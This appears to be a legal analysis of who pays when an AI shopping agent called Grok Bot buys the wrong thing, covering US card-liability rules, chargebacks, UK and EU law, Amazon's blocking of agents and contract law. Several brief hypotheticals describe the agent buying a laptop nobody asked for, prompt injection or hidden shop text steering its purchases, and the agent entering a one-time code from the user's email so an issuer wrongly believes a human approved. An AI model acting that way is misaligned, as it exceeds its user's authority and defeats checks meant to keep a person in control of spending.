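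A cardholder has a stronger case if Grok Bot makes a purchase when he hasn't asked it to buy anything. Suppose he sent it a photo of his card to book one flight, and three weeks later it used the card to order a $1,200 laptop. He could argue that its permission ended with the flight. The issuer would answer that he left the card with the agent and never told anyone the permission had ended. A court could side with either, but he would have to return the laptop, because keeping it would count as benefiting from the purchase.

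If a $600 ticket counts as unauthorized, the user owes $0, because the agent used only the card's details online. If it counts as authorized, the user owes the full $600. The $50 limit doesn't apply in either case.

The evidence would usually favor the issuer. When it investigates a claim, it can compare the charge with the cardholder's earlier purchases, check where the goods went, and ask what he knows about whoever used the card. A ticket in his name or a parcel sent to his home looks like something he ordered. But the issuer cannot reject his claim solely because he has no police report.

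Paying through Link would strengthen the issuer's case further, because the user's approval of the spend request is a record that he agreed to pay that airline that amount.

The law does not require the issuer to hold a cardholder liable, so the issuer can always choose to forgive a charge. It might write off a small one to keep a good customer, but the cardholder has no right to insist on this.

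### Billing errors

A cardholder can also dispute a charge that he or his agent authorized if the merchant did not deliver what it sold. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* counts this as a billing error. The official examples include late delivery, delivery to the wrong place, and delivery of the wrong item or quantity.

This helps only if the merchant made the mistake. If Grok Bot orders one pair of shoes and the shop sends two, the second pair is a billing error, but if Grok Bot orders two pairs by mistake, the shop has delivered what it agreed to.

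The rule also covers goods that the consumer did not accept, so the user might refuse delivery of the second pair. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), consumers may be more able to back out of an agent's purchase under this rule than under the rules on unauthorized use. But in the CFPB's example, a customer refuses goods because they do not match the contract, and the second pair matches the contract Grok Bot made. State law determines what counts as acceptance. Complaints about the quality of goods the consumer has accepted are not billing errors.

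The issuer must receive a written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. If Grok Bot bought something on October 15 and the issuer sent the statement on October 31, the notice has to arrive by December 30. The notice should identify the account and the charge and explain what went wrong. A phone call is not enough, though many issuers accept notices online.

The issuer must then acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Meanwhile, the cardholder does not have to pay the disputed amount, and the issuer cannot report it as delinquent. If the issuer fails to follow the procedure in time, it generally has to credit the amount even if there was no error.

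Someone who books months ahead can miss the deadline without being careless, and so can a user who waits for SpaceX to answer a claim. Users are better off notifying the issuer first, since they can still write to SpaceX.

The user generally keeps this right when he pays through an intermediary such as Link, if his credit card is charged the full amount at the time of purchase. The right would not cover a purchase made from a balance he had loaded onto a payment account earlier.

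### Claims against the merchant

Regulation Z also lets a cardholder use against the issuer most claims he has against the merchant. If a shop refuses to refund a broken camera, for example, he can refuse to pay the issuer for it. The right does not depend on the 60-day notice, but it has other conditions:

- He must first have tried in good faith to resolve the dispute with the merchant.
- The purchase must have cost more than $50.
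- It must have taken place in his home state or within 100 miles of his address.
- He can withhold only what he still owes on that purchase when he first complains.

The distance rule is awkward to apply to online shopping, because where an internet purchase takes place depends on state law. A court might well place it at the customer's home. Neither the distance rule nor the $50 minimum applies if the merchant and the issuer are closely connected, as with a store's own card.

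The condition about unpaid debt often matters more, because a customer who pays his bill in full every month will usually have nothing left to withhold. If he still owes $200 on a $600 purchase, he can withhold at most $200 and any related interest.

None of this gives the cardholder a claim when the merchant has done nothing wrong. The airline that sold Grok Bot a ticket for March 21 was ready to fly the passenger that day, so he has no complaint about the airline that he could use against the issuer.

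### Debit cards

A user who sends a photo of a debit card has less protection. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, has three levels of liability for unauthorized transfers. They are set out in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the government's online text:

| When the user tells the bank | Most he can owe |
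|---|---:|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | No limit on transfers after the 60 days |

Suppose a thief takes $2,000 with a stolen debit card. Most of the money is taken more than two business days after the user learned of the theft. If the user waited ten days to call the bank, he could owe $500. If he also ignored his statement for 60 days and the thief then took another $3,000, he could owe $3,500. The bank would have to show that an earlier call would have prevented the later losses.

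The unlimited liability tier does not apply to the first $2,000. Consumer Compliance Outlook (2021), a Federal Reserve publication, warned that some banks get this wrong. After 60 days a bank no longer has to follow the formal procedure for resolving errors, but the limits on liability still apply.

A cardholder may owe less when a card number leaks than when the card is stolen. The $50 and $500 tiers depend on the "loss or theft of the access device", and someone whose number has been copied still has his card. On that reading, he would owe nothing if he reported the charges within the 60 days. This is uncertain, because a bank could argue that the number is itself a means of access.

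A debit card purchase also takes money out of the user's account at once, and he may need that money for rent while the bank investigates. If the bank needs more than ten business days, it generally has to credit the account provisionally.

For mistaken purchases, the test for unauthorized transfers starts out more favorable to the user than the credit card test. A transfer is unauthorized if the person making it lacked actual authority, so the bank could not rely on apparent authority. An agent that books the wrong date has arguably exceeded its actual authority.

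But an exclusion removes most of this protection. The definition in the U.S. Code leaves out transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives the card to a family member or coworker is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given. Sending Grok Bot a photo of the card looks very much like furnishing it.

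Regulation E also has no equivalent of the billing error for undelivered goods. A debit card customer whose parcel never arrives depends on the merchant or the card network's chargeback rules.

### Is Grok Bot a "person"?

The exclusion for furnished cards covers transfers by a "person", which the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines as "a natural person or an organization". Because software is neither, a user could argue that the exclusion does not apply to Grok Bot, and that a mistaken purchase it makes with his debit card is unauthorized.

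The argument has a serious flaw, because an unauthorized transfer is defined as one that a "person other than the consumer" initiates. If Grok Bot is not a person, its purchase does not meet that definition either, and the user does not get the protection he was trying to claim.

A bank could also treat Grok Bot as the user's tool, like a browser that fills in a form or software that pays a bill on schedule, and treat its purchases as the user's own. SpaceXSI's written terms similarly make the user responsible for whatever the agent does.

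The bank could instead argue that the relevant person is SpaceXSI, the company that runs the agent. A company is an organization, but the user gave it his card, so the exclusion would apply as usual. Under either argument, he would pay for the wrong ticket.

The definition helps the user more when an outsider takes control of Grok Bot. If an attacker uses a prompt injection to make Grok Bot pay a fake shop, the attacker is a person, has no authority, and never received the card from the user. But the bank would reply that Grok Bot made the payment with a card the user had given it.

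Credit card users have a better answer to that reply than debit card users do. The comments to Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, count a transaction as unauthorized if someone obtained the card through fraud "or otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. The matching comment to Regulation E, which covers debit cards, mentions only obtaining the card or other access device through fraud. That difference could decide who pays when an attacker deceives the agent without learning the card number.

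### What regulators and lawyers have said

No US regulator is known to have settled how these tests apply to AI agents. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells chargeback services to merchants, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It quotes Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller, who in September listed liability among the unsolved problems of agent shopping. It also quotes FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said the same month that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. Ferguson's warning might help a user with a complaint against SpaceX, but not with one against the card issuer.

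Lawyers disagree about whether consumers or banks bear more of the risk from AI purchases. Goodwin argues that once a consumer gives an agent his debit credentials, its payments are presumed authorized, even if they go beyond what he intended, and that the credit card test arguably leads to the same result. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned banks that AI purchases could dramatically increase what they owe under Regulation E. Goodwin's view fits the CFPB's comments better. Lande's warning would come true mainly if courts decided that giving a card to software does not count as furnishing it to a person, or if attackers often took control of agents.

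The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors wider use of AI, argued in *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) that Regulation E offers no clear framework for an agent that orders the wrong item or quantity. According to Chargeflow, the think tank wants the CFPB to change the rule so that people who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. In June, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois similarly questioned whether the law was ready for "when a payment goes off the rails" because of an agent, in *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), published by his office.

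The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, told members of Congress that consumer protection law clearly applies whether or not a company uses AI, and asked them to watch how it applies to AI agents. But under the existing card rules, the user would probably have to pay for an agent's mistaken purchase.

Many users will not know any of this when they see the charge. In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected people whose agent had booked the wrong hotel to try returns or chargebacks. Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay* describes the likely argument: the customer calls the purchase unauthorized, while the bank and the merchant call it valid. A user in that position is better off telling the issuer that he gave the agent his card, because if he says only that he did not make the purchase, the issuer may later conclude that he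 misled it.

### Zero-liability policies and the card photo

Visa and Mastercard both go further than the law by promising that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorized use. Visa requires cardholders to protect their card carefully and notify the issuer immediately. Mastercard requires reasonable care in protecting the card from loss or theft, and prompt reporting. Both exclude some business cards and some prepaid cards. Visa's policy also excludes payments its network did not process.

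Visa tells issuers to replace the lost money within five business days after the cardholder reports the loss, but issuers may delay or withhold the money because of gross negligence, fraud or late reporting.

These policies also cover only unauthorized use, so they do little for a mistaken purchase. For agents in Visa's own program, Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of October 24, 2026 make the cardholder responsible for anything an "Agentic Payment Provider" does. That term probably doesn't cover an agent that types in card digits from a photo.

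After a leak, an issuer could argue that sending a card photo to an AI chat is careless. SpaceXAI's advice to keep payment details out of the chat would support that argument. A photo can also stay in the chat for years, while a number read out over the phone usually isn't kept.

The user can reply that people routinely give their card details to hotels, restaurants and websites they have never used before. Grok Bot is a paid product from a large company, and Musk, who runs the company, told people to photograph their cards. Mastercard's condition also concerns loss or theft of the card, and the user still has his. An issuer would have difficulty showing gross negligence, at least by someone who had not read the later warning.

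The dispute would rarely matter for a credit card. The statute doesn't require cardholders to be careful, so a user who lost the network's protection would still owe at most $50, and nothing if the thief used only the card number online. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, written for lenders, calls these limits much more expansive than those in Regulation E.

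Losing the protection of the network's policy would matter more with a debit card, where it could save the user up to $500. Even then, the bank could not use his carelessness to raise his liability above the legal tiers. The official comments to Regulation E rule out such an increase even for a customer who writes his PIN on the card.

Businesses have weaker rights than consumers. The $50 credit card limit covers business cards too, but a company with ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and the billing error and merchant claim rules apply only to consumer credit. An employee who gives Grok Bot a company card should check his employer's policy, because Regulation Z does not limit what he might owe for his own misuse of the card.

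### The four invented cases

The earlier cases assumed that nobody but SpaceX would pay. The table instead shows what the user could probably recover from the card issuer under US law if he used a personal card and reported the problem in time.

| Invented case | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---:|---:|
| A $600 ticket for the wrong date | $0 | $0 |
| A $250 order from a fake store | $250 | $0, unless a chargeback succeeds |
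| A $2,000 theft with a copied card number | $2,000 | $1,500 to $2,000 |
| An $80 item the user dislikes | $0 | $0 |

The traveler fares worst and would bear the whole $850 loss. He gave Grok Bot the card to buy a flight, and the airline sold the agent a valid ticket, so that charge was not a billing error. The replacement seat and the wasted hotel night were not billing errors either.

The buyer of the headphones also authorized his purchase, but the store never delivered them, so he can dispute the $250 charge as a billing error. He does not have to contact the criminals before disputing it. If they later reuse his card number, the new charges are unauthorized, and he can report them separately.

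If the stolen card is a debit card, how much the user recovers depends on how quickly he calls the bank and whether the card network's policy applies. With a credit card, he would recover the full $2,000 by law, so he would not need Musk's promise for the stolen money.

The owner of the fruit bowl has no claim on the card issuer, because the shop sent the bowl that Grok Bot ordered, and disliking how it looks does not count as a billing error.

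### The United Kingdom and the European Union

UK and EU rules also protect people well against thieves but leave it unclear who bears the loss from a mistaken purchase. A cardholder's share of an unauthorized payment is normally at most £35 in the UK and €50 in the EU, and they have up to 13 months to report it. Gross negligence can remove the limit, so an EU bank has more reason than an American one to object to a card photo. In the UK, a cardholder generally owes nothing for a thief's online purchases unless they acted fraudulently. UK credit card issuers also share liability for a merchant's breach of contract on items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, but that does not help when the merchant delivered what the agent ordered. If the agent buys the wrong ticket, the main issue is whether the customer's consent covered that purchase. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment,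 who carries the loss?* (2026) describes this problem as an authorized agent producing an unauthorized outcome. The UK government accepts that its rules were not designed for autonomous AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future-proof framework for payments* (2026). In *Modernising payment services regulation*, HM Treasury sought views on whether the rules on consent and liability need updating. The consultation closed on October 6, and the Treasury had not published its response by mid-November. The UK's financial regulator is also considering changes, Payment Expert (2026) reported. On November 11, the European Commission proposed a law that would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask before each purchase, but it is not yet in force.

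## When does the merchant bear the loss?

A merchant that delivers exactly what Grok Bot ordered can usually keep the money, unless its return policy or a consumer law requires a refund. When a thief uses a leaked card number online, the merchant usually loses both the goods and the payment.

### Returning what the agent ordered

No general US law lets customers return online purchases just because they don't want them. If Grok Bot orders two pairs of shoes instead of one, the shop has to refund the second pair only if its return policy provides for it. Many shops take back unworn shoes for about 30 days, so the mistake may cost the user only the postage. In California and New York, a shop that doesn't display its return policy generally has to accept unused goods for 30 days.

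The user doesn't have to explain that an AI agent placed the order, because the shop mainly cares about the date and the condition of the goods. The owner of the ugly fruit bowl has no claim on his card issuer, but he may still get his $80 back by returning the bowl.

Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. That right would cover the bowl and the second pair of shoes, but not plane tickets or hotel rooms for particular dates.

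### Canceling a flight within 24 hours

US regulations give air travelers 24 hours to undo a wrong booking made at least a week before departure. Under 14 CFR 259.5, an airline must let customers either hold a fare for that time without paying or cancel within it without penalty. The rule was still in the eCFR in July 2026.

An airline does not have to offer both options, according to the travel site Daily Passport. The rule applies to American and foreign airlines on flights to, from or within the United States, and it includes basic economy tickets. It guarantees a refund but not a free change of date. If Grok Bot books March 21 instead of March 12, the user has to cancel and buy a new ticket at the current fare. If that fare has risen from $600 to $680, the mistake costs the user $80.

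The 24 hours start when the agent makes the booking, even if the user is asleep. In the invented case, the traveler discovered the wrong date at the airport, long after the 24 hours had ended. If he had read the confirmation email on the day of the booking, he could probably have canceled and avoided the whole $850 loss. The Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013) forbids airlines to deceive customers who ask about canceling during that time.

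The rule's one-week minimum before departure applies to the flight the agent actually booked. Someone who needs to fly in three days normally has no right to cancel, but if Grok Bot mistakenly books him a flight nine days away, the rule covers that ticket.

Where the agent buys the ticket also matters. The rule binds airlines, and The Vacationer, another travel site, says it does not cover bookings through online travel agencies, although many of them have similar policies. Some airlines may be more flexible. Cathay Pacific's *US DOT 24hrs Rule*, a notice to travel agencies, describes the rule as applying to all bookings made in the US, including those paid for with points.

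An agent that books through a travel agency to save its user $10 could lose him the right to a $600 refund. United's restrictions on AI agents could have the same effect if they lead Grok Bot to buy from an agency instead of from the airline. A user can reduce this risk by telling the agent to book directly with the airline, or by making the purchase himself if the airline refuses the agent.

Separate airline rules, described in the Federal Register's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024), would help the traveler only if the airline happened to cancel or significantly change the March 21 flight.

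### How a fraud chargeback works

Suppose a thief copies a card number from Grok Bot's cloud computer and uses it to buy a $900 laptop online. The details of the dispute vary between card networks, but it usually goes like this:

1. The cardholder tells his issuer that he did not make the purchase. The networks generally give issuers 120 days from the transaction to start a fraud dispute.
2. The issuer credits him with $900 and sends the dispute through the network. The shop's bank takes $900 from the shop and adds a fee, often $15 to $25.
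3. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence, usually within one to three weeks. It might include the delivery address, proof of delivery, and details of the computer that placed the order.
4. The issuer reviews the evidence. If it agrees with the shop, it puts the charge back on the cardholder's bill. Otherwise, the shop's bank can ask the network to decide, and the losing side pays a fee that can reach several hundred dollars.

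The shop has already shipped the laptop. If the laptop cost the shop $800 and the dispute fee is $20, the shop has lost $820. Shops often have to pay the fee even if they win, so many don't contest small disputes.

The networks' rules normally make the merchant responsible for fraud when the card is not present. In a physical store with a chip reader, the issuer usually bears the cost of a counterfeit card. An online shop can check the security code and billing address, but a thief who found photos of both sides of the card could enter the correct code.

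Visa introduced an exception in 2023 for merchants that can connect a disputed order to the cardholder's earlier purchases. The merchant needs two undisputed purchases on the same card, made between 120 and 365 days before the dispute. At least two details have to match across the orders. One must be the internet address or the device, and another could be the customer's login or delivery address.

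A customer's first order through Grok Bot would often fail this test. He may have bought from the shop for years on his own laptop, but the new order comes from a cloud computer with a different internet address. His Grok Bot orders could eventually provide the match if the cloud computer's details stay the same, but the agent launched on August 11, 2026, so no Grok Bot order will be 120 days old until December 9.

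A match could also mislead the issuer. If an attacker uses a prompt injection to make Grok Bot buy something, the order comes from the user's own cloud computer and perhaps from his account with the shop, so it looks the same to the merchant as an order the user wanted.

### When the card issuer checks the buyer

A merchant can usually avoid liability for fraud by using 3-D Secure, a system through which the card issuer authenticates the buyer during checkout. The merchant's software sends the issuer details of the purchase and the device. The issuer may authenticate the buyer from these details alone, or it may ask him to enter a code sent to his phone or approve the payment in his banking app. If the issuer authenticates the buyer and the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the issuer normally bears the loss.

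Many US merchants skip this check because some customers give up when a purchase takes an extra step. EU and UK law requires strong authentication for many online payments.

With Grok Bot, the user would often have to complete the check himself. An issuer has more reason to ask for a code when the payment comes from an unfamiliar computer in a data center, and the agent is supposed to hand control to the user at that point. The code would stop a thief who had only the card number. It would do little to prevent a booking for the wrong date, because the request for the code shows a $600 payment to an airline but not usually the day of the flight. A user who had entered the code would also find it harder to dispute the payment as unauthorized.

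The check is weaker if the agent can complete it alone. If a user has connected Grok Bot to the email account that receives his codes, the agent could read a code and enter it, and the issuer would wrongly conclude that a human had approved the purchase.

The table shows who usually bears the cost of the original purchase if the merchant is honest and the user reports the problem in time.

| What happened | No 3-D Secure | Issuer authenticated the buyer |
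|---|---|---|
| A thief used a leaked credit card number | Merchant | Issuer |
| The merchant never delivered the goods | Merchant | Merchant |
| Grok Bot ordered the wrong thing and the merchant delivered it | User | User |

### "My bot did it"

A customer may not recognize a charge that his own agent made. The issuer should not treat the charge as fraud if he explains that his bot made it, but will probably start a fraud chargeback if he says only that he did not buy the item. The merchant's records may then support his claim, because they show an order from a new device in a data center, as they might if a thief had placed it.

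The merchant could therefore lose a dispute over an order that the customer's agent really placed. The best evidence would be the user's conversation with Grok Bot, but the merchant cannot see it and cannot use the networks' procedure to make SpaceXSI hand it over.

Merchants call it friendly fraud when a real customer disputes a purchase he made. The shop loses the same amount whether the customer is lying or simply forgot that he had scheduled a grocery order. Shops would have better evidence if agents identified themselves at checkout, because the record would show that an agent had placed the order and which company ran that agent.

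These disputes could become common even if few orders go wrong. *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026) reports that, according to Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people had set up the company's agent, over a quarter of its users shopped with it, and the average purchase was above $200. That suggests at least 2.5 million shoppers. As a made-up example, if one in 1,000 of them disputed a single $200 purchase, merchants would face 2,500 disputes worth $500,000. Grok Bot has fewer users than Meta's agent.

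Amazon's Buy for Me feature sends an AI agent to buy from other retailers' websites, and those retailers handle the returns. *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, reports that Amazon displayed a US stationery shop's small stress ball as a large version that the shop didn't sell. Customers received the small one and asked the shop for refunds. The owner had to explain that Amazon's AI had made the mistake and that the shop had sent what the order specified.

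The shop had a good argument that it owed nothing, but winning might not have been worth the trouble. If a stress ball costs $12 and a chargeback fee is $15, refunding the customer is cheaper. The owner had never asked to join the program. Amazon replied that merchants can leave at any time and that the feature helps them reach more customers.

### Amazon's block on Grok Bot

Amazon is stricter with other companies' agents on its own site. On October 15, 2026, the day of Musk's promise, an X user whose Bot handled his Amazon returns complained that Amazon was stopping Grok Bot from placing orders. A screenshot showed a notice that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent would violate the terms the customer had accepted, 字母榜 reported.

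Musk advised using Grok Bot on other websites, where he said it could find cheaper products. He also wrote, "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon." Mullick (2026) noted in *Elon Musk hints at launching Amazon competitor* that he had announced no concrete plans for one.

Apart from the notice, Amazon does not appear to have explained why it blocked Grok Bot in particular. It gave fuller reasons in September, when it blocked Meta's Muse. According to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026), it had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and captured customers' login details. Meta responded that Muse could not see passwords or payment information, because a protected system stored them.

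An Amazon spokesperson argued that shopping apps should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The spokesperson compared them to food delivery apps, which usually need an arrangement with a restaurant. On this view, a shopping agent needs the merchant's permission as well as the customer's.

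Some of Amazon's concerns could apply to Grok Bot, since it keeps logins on a cloud computer and fills in ordinary web pages. But Amazon also has a commercial motive. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and an agent that goes straight to a product may never show its user the ads. Amazon also sells through its own shopping assistant, which gave its chief executive, Andy Jassy, a reason to tell investors on October 29 that buying through outside agents was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly".

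Amazon has had less success in court. It sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to stop using Comet to buy from Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). A federal appeals court reversed that order in August. It reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon and the agent was only a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity committed computer fraud. The court refused to rehear the case on September 10.

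The ruling does not require Amazon to allow agents. Amazon can still enforce its terms and use technical blocks, as it did with Muse ten days later. 财联社's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应：应做个竞品购物网站* (2026) cites an argument by Paul Graham, a founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, that banning agents gives Amazon's competitors a rare chance to grow.

Some of those competitors have welcomed agents. Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, work with Muse. On October 13, Shopify opened its catalog of more than a billion products to other compatible agents, which can pay through its Shop Pay wallet. SpaceXSI listed Shop Pay among Grok Bot's payment options a month later, so the agent can probably buy from many of the shops in that catalog.

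Amazon was still blocking outside shopping agents on November 10, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). There is no public sign that it has since made an exception for Grok Bot.

### What a block means for an order

If Amazon stops Grok Bot before checkout, there is no order and no charge. The user may miss a sale price, but Amazon, not Grok Bot, would have caused that loss.

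If Amazon blocks Grok Bot after checkout, the order still stands, but the user has to track, cancel or return it himself. Suppose Grok Bot orders a $90 coffee grinder and the user expects it to handle the return. If the block prevents the return and nobody notices before Amazon's deadline, he could lose $90. He would have a reasonable claim under Musk's promise if Grok Bot had told him it arranged the return, but a weak one if it had promptly told him that Amazon blocked it and he did nothing.

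If a customer ignores the notice and keeps sending an agent, Amazon could close their account, which its conditions of use allow. The August promise to cover anything Grok Bot "messes up" might include the loss of an account, but the October wording probably does not. A customer who broke Amazon's terms would still have the right to dispute a charge for goods that never arrived.

Following Musk's advice to shop outside Amazon also carries a risk, because an agent looking for a lower price may choose a small shop with a strict return policy, or a fake shop. If a real shop refuses returns, the user would have to rely on SpaceX to cover an unwanted order.

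## Who is legally responsible when an AI agent errs?

If Grok Bot books the wrong $600 flight, US law will probably hold the user to the purchase and give him only a weak claim against SpaceXSI, the company that provides the agent. The airline can keep the money because it has a valid contract with him, whoever caused the mistake. Whether SpaceXSI owes him the $600 depends on different rules, which courts developed mostly for injuries, defective goods and bad advice.

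### Is the user bound by what the agent buys?

The main US law on this point is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have adopted it. New York has its own law, and a federal statute with a similar rule applies nationwide. The model act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to act without a person's review, a definition broad enough to include Grok Bot.

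Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with an individual, or with another electronic agent even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. So when Grok Bot completes an airline's checkout page, the booking is a contract even if the user is asleep and no airline employee sees the order. Contract law normally requires people to intend a deal, and according to the act's official comments, that intention comes from how the machine is programmed and used.

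Under Section 9, a contract is a person's own if the order was his act. The comments count the acts of his electronic agent as his, because they treat the agent as his tool. For example, a computer might be programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. Grok Bot's case is harder because the traveler never chose March 21, whereas the computer's owner chose the stock level himself. But the traveler gave the agent his card and told it to buy a flight, so a court would very likely treat the booking as his.

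A purchase nobody requested is harder to attribute to the user. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that courts should ask when an earlier delegation and the agent's later actions together amount to the user's agreement. That depends partly on whether the agent made only decisions the user had left to it. For example, a user who requests a flight lets the agent choose the seat, but does not authorize it to buy a laptop three weeks later.

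### The rule on errors

Section 10 lets an individual cancel a purchase if he made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and had no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The usual example is a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website that has no confirmation page. He must notify the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

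The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the section could also let people out of purchases their own AI agents make. But the official comments limit this right to errors by human beings and leave an electronic agent's error to the general law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Most shops also display the order before taking payment. If Grok Bot clicked through that page, the shop can argue that it offered an opportunity to correct the date.

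Under the general law of mistake, one side's error rarely undoes a contract. The mistaken buyer usually has to show that the seller caused the error or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair ("unconscionable"). For example, an airline that sells a seat for March 21 has no reason to suspect that the passenger wanted March 12.

Customers have a better argument when the shop provides the agent. On March 22, 2026, Target changed its terms to make customers responsible for purchases by its planned AI assistant, including mistaken ones, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026). If a customer mistypes a quantity and the assistant places the order without letting him correct it, section 10 should override those terms. If the assistant itself chooses the wrong item, he can argue that Target caused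 the mistake.

### Mistaken trades by algorithms

The best-known court decision on mistakes in deals between computer programs comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own software to place most of the standing orders there. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the software, which could then no longer get outside prices. The exchange's system flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

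The seller was B2C2, a trading firm. One of its directors had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the firm's software could keep running if the exchange had too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid around 250 times the going price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

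In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by canceling them. Nobody knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. The buyers could have escaped the contracts only if he had known, or should have known, that nobody would accept his price except by mistake, and had set out to exploit this, but the judges found that he had not.

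One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) contrasts his approach with the majority's. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The wrong-date ticket fails both tests. The airline's programmers wrote the website to sell seats, not to exploit AI agents' mistakes, and a reasonable employee who saw the booking would not notice anything odd. The result might be different if a shop hid text on its page to make AI agents add a $90 warranty.

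The majority also relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. An AI model may choose March 12 on one attempt and March 21 on the next, though no programmer chose either date. The decision therefore offers less guidance about what a Grok Bot user or his agent "knew", and it does not bind US courts.

### Unexpected actions under the UN model law

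The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), drafted by the United Nations commission on trade law, expressly covers systems with unpredictable output. It is a text for countries to adopt, not a treaty. Article 7 attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. If it is unclear who that person is, relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

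Article 8, which countries can leave out, contains an exception. The other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The following examples are invented.

| What the agent orders | Could the seller rely on the order under Article 8? |
|---|---|
| A ticket for March 21 instead of March 12 | Yes, because the order looks normal |
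| Two pairs of shoes instead of one | Yes, because many customers buy two |
| 400 pairs of shoes for delivery to an apartment | Probably not, because the shop should have noticed |
| A $90 warranty that hidden text on the shop's page made the agent add | No, because the shop planned it |

The exception therefore helps with extreme errors, where a shop might well cancel the order anyway, but not with the ordinary errors that are likely to be most common. UNCITRAL also left the user's claims against the system's provider to be decided under other laws.

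### A human assistant could owe the user money

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, covers both who has to pay the seller and who bears the loss from a mistake. Suppose a man tells his assistant to book a flight for March 12 and she books March 21. If the airline reasonably believed that she could book for him, he has to pay for the ticket. But she may have to compensate him because she didn't follow his instructions.

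The second step fails with Grok Bot because software has no money and cannot owe anyone a legal duty. The user therefore bears the loss unless they have a claim against a person or a company.

The user could argue that SpaceXSI is his real agent and that Grok Bot is only the means it uses to act for him. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises this possibility for companies that offer buying agents. If SpaceXSI had agreed to act for him and under his direction, it would owe him a duty to follow his instructions. SpaceXSI would answer that it supplies a tool and that its written terms make him responsible for what the tool does.

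The August 2026 appeals court ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity gives SpaceXSI some support, since the judges treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as the user's tool. But according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the ruling depended on how Perplexity's product worked. Perplexity's browser runs on the user's own computer, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Grok Bot's browser runs on a cloud computer that comes with the service, so it is harder to argue that only the user is dealing with the shop.

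The judges were interpreting the word "access" in computer crime laws and wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left other claims open, including negligence and other civil wrongs. No US court is known to have decided who pays for an AI agent's mistaken purchase.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

To win a negligence suit against SpaceXSI, the user would have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused his loss. A wrong date doesn't prove carelessness, because even a well-built agent makes some errors. He would need more specific evidence, for example that the company knew Grok Bot often confused dates and did not add a check before payment.

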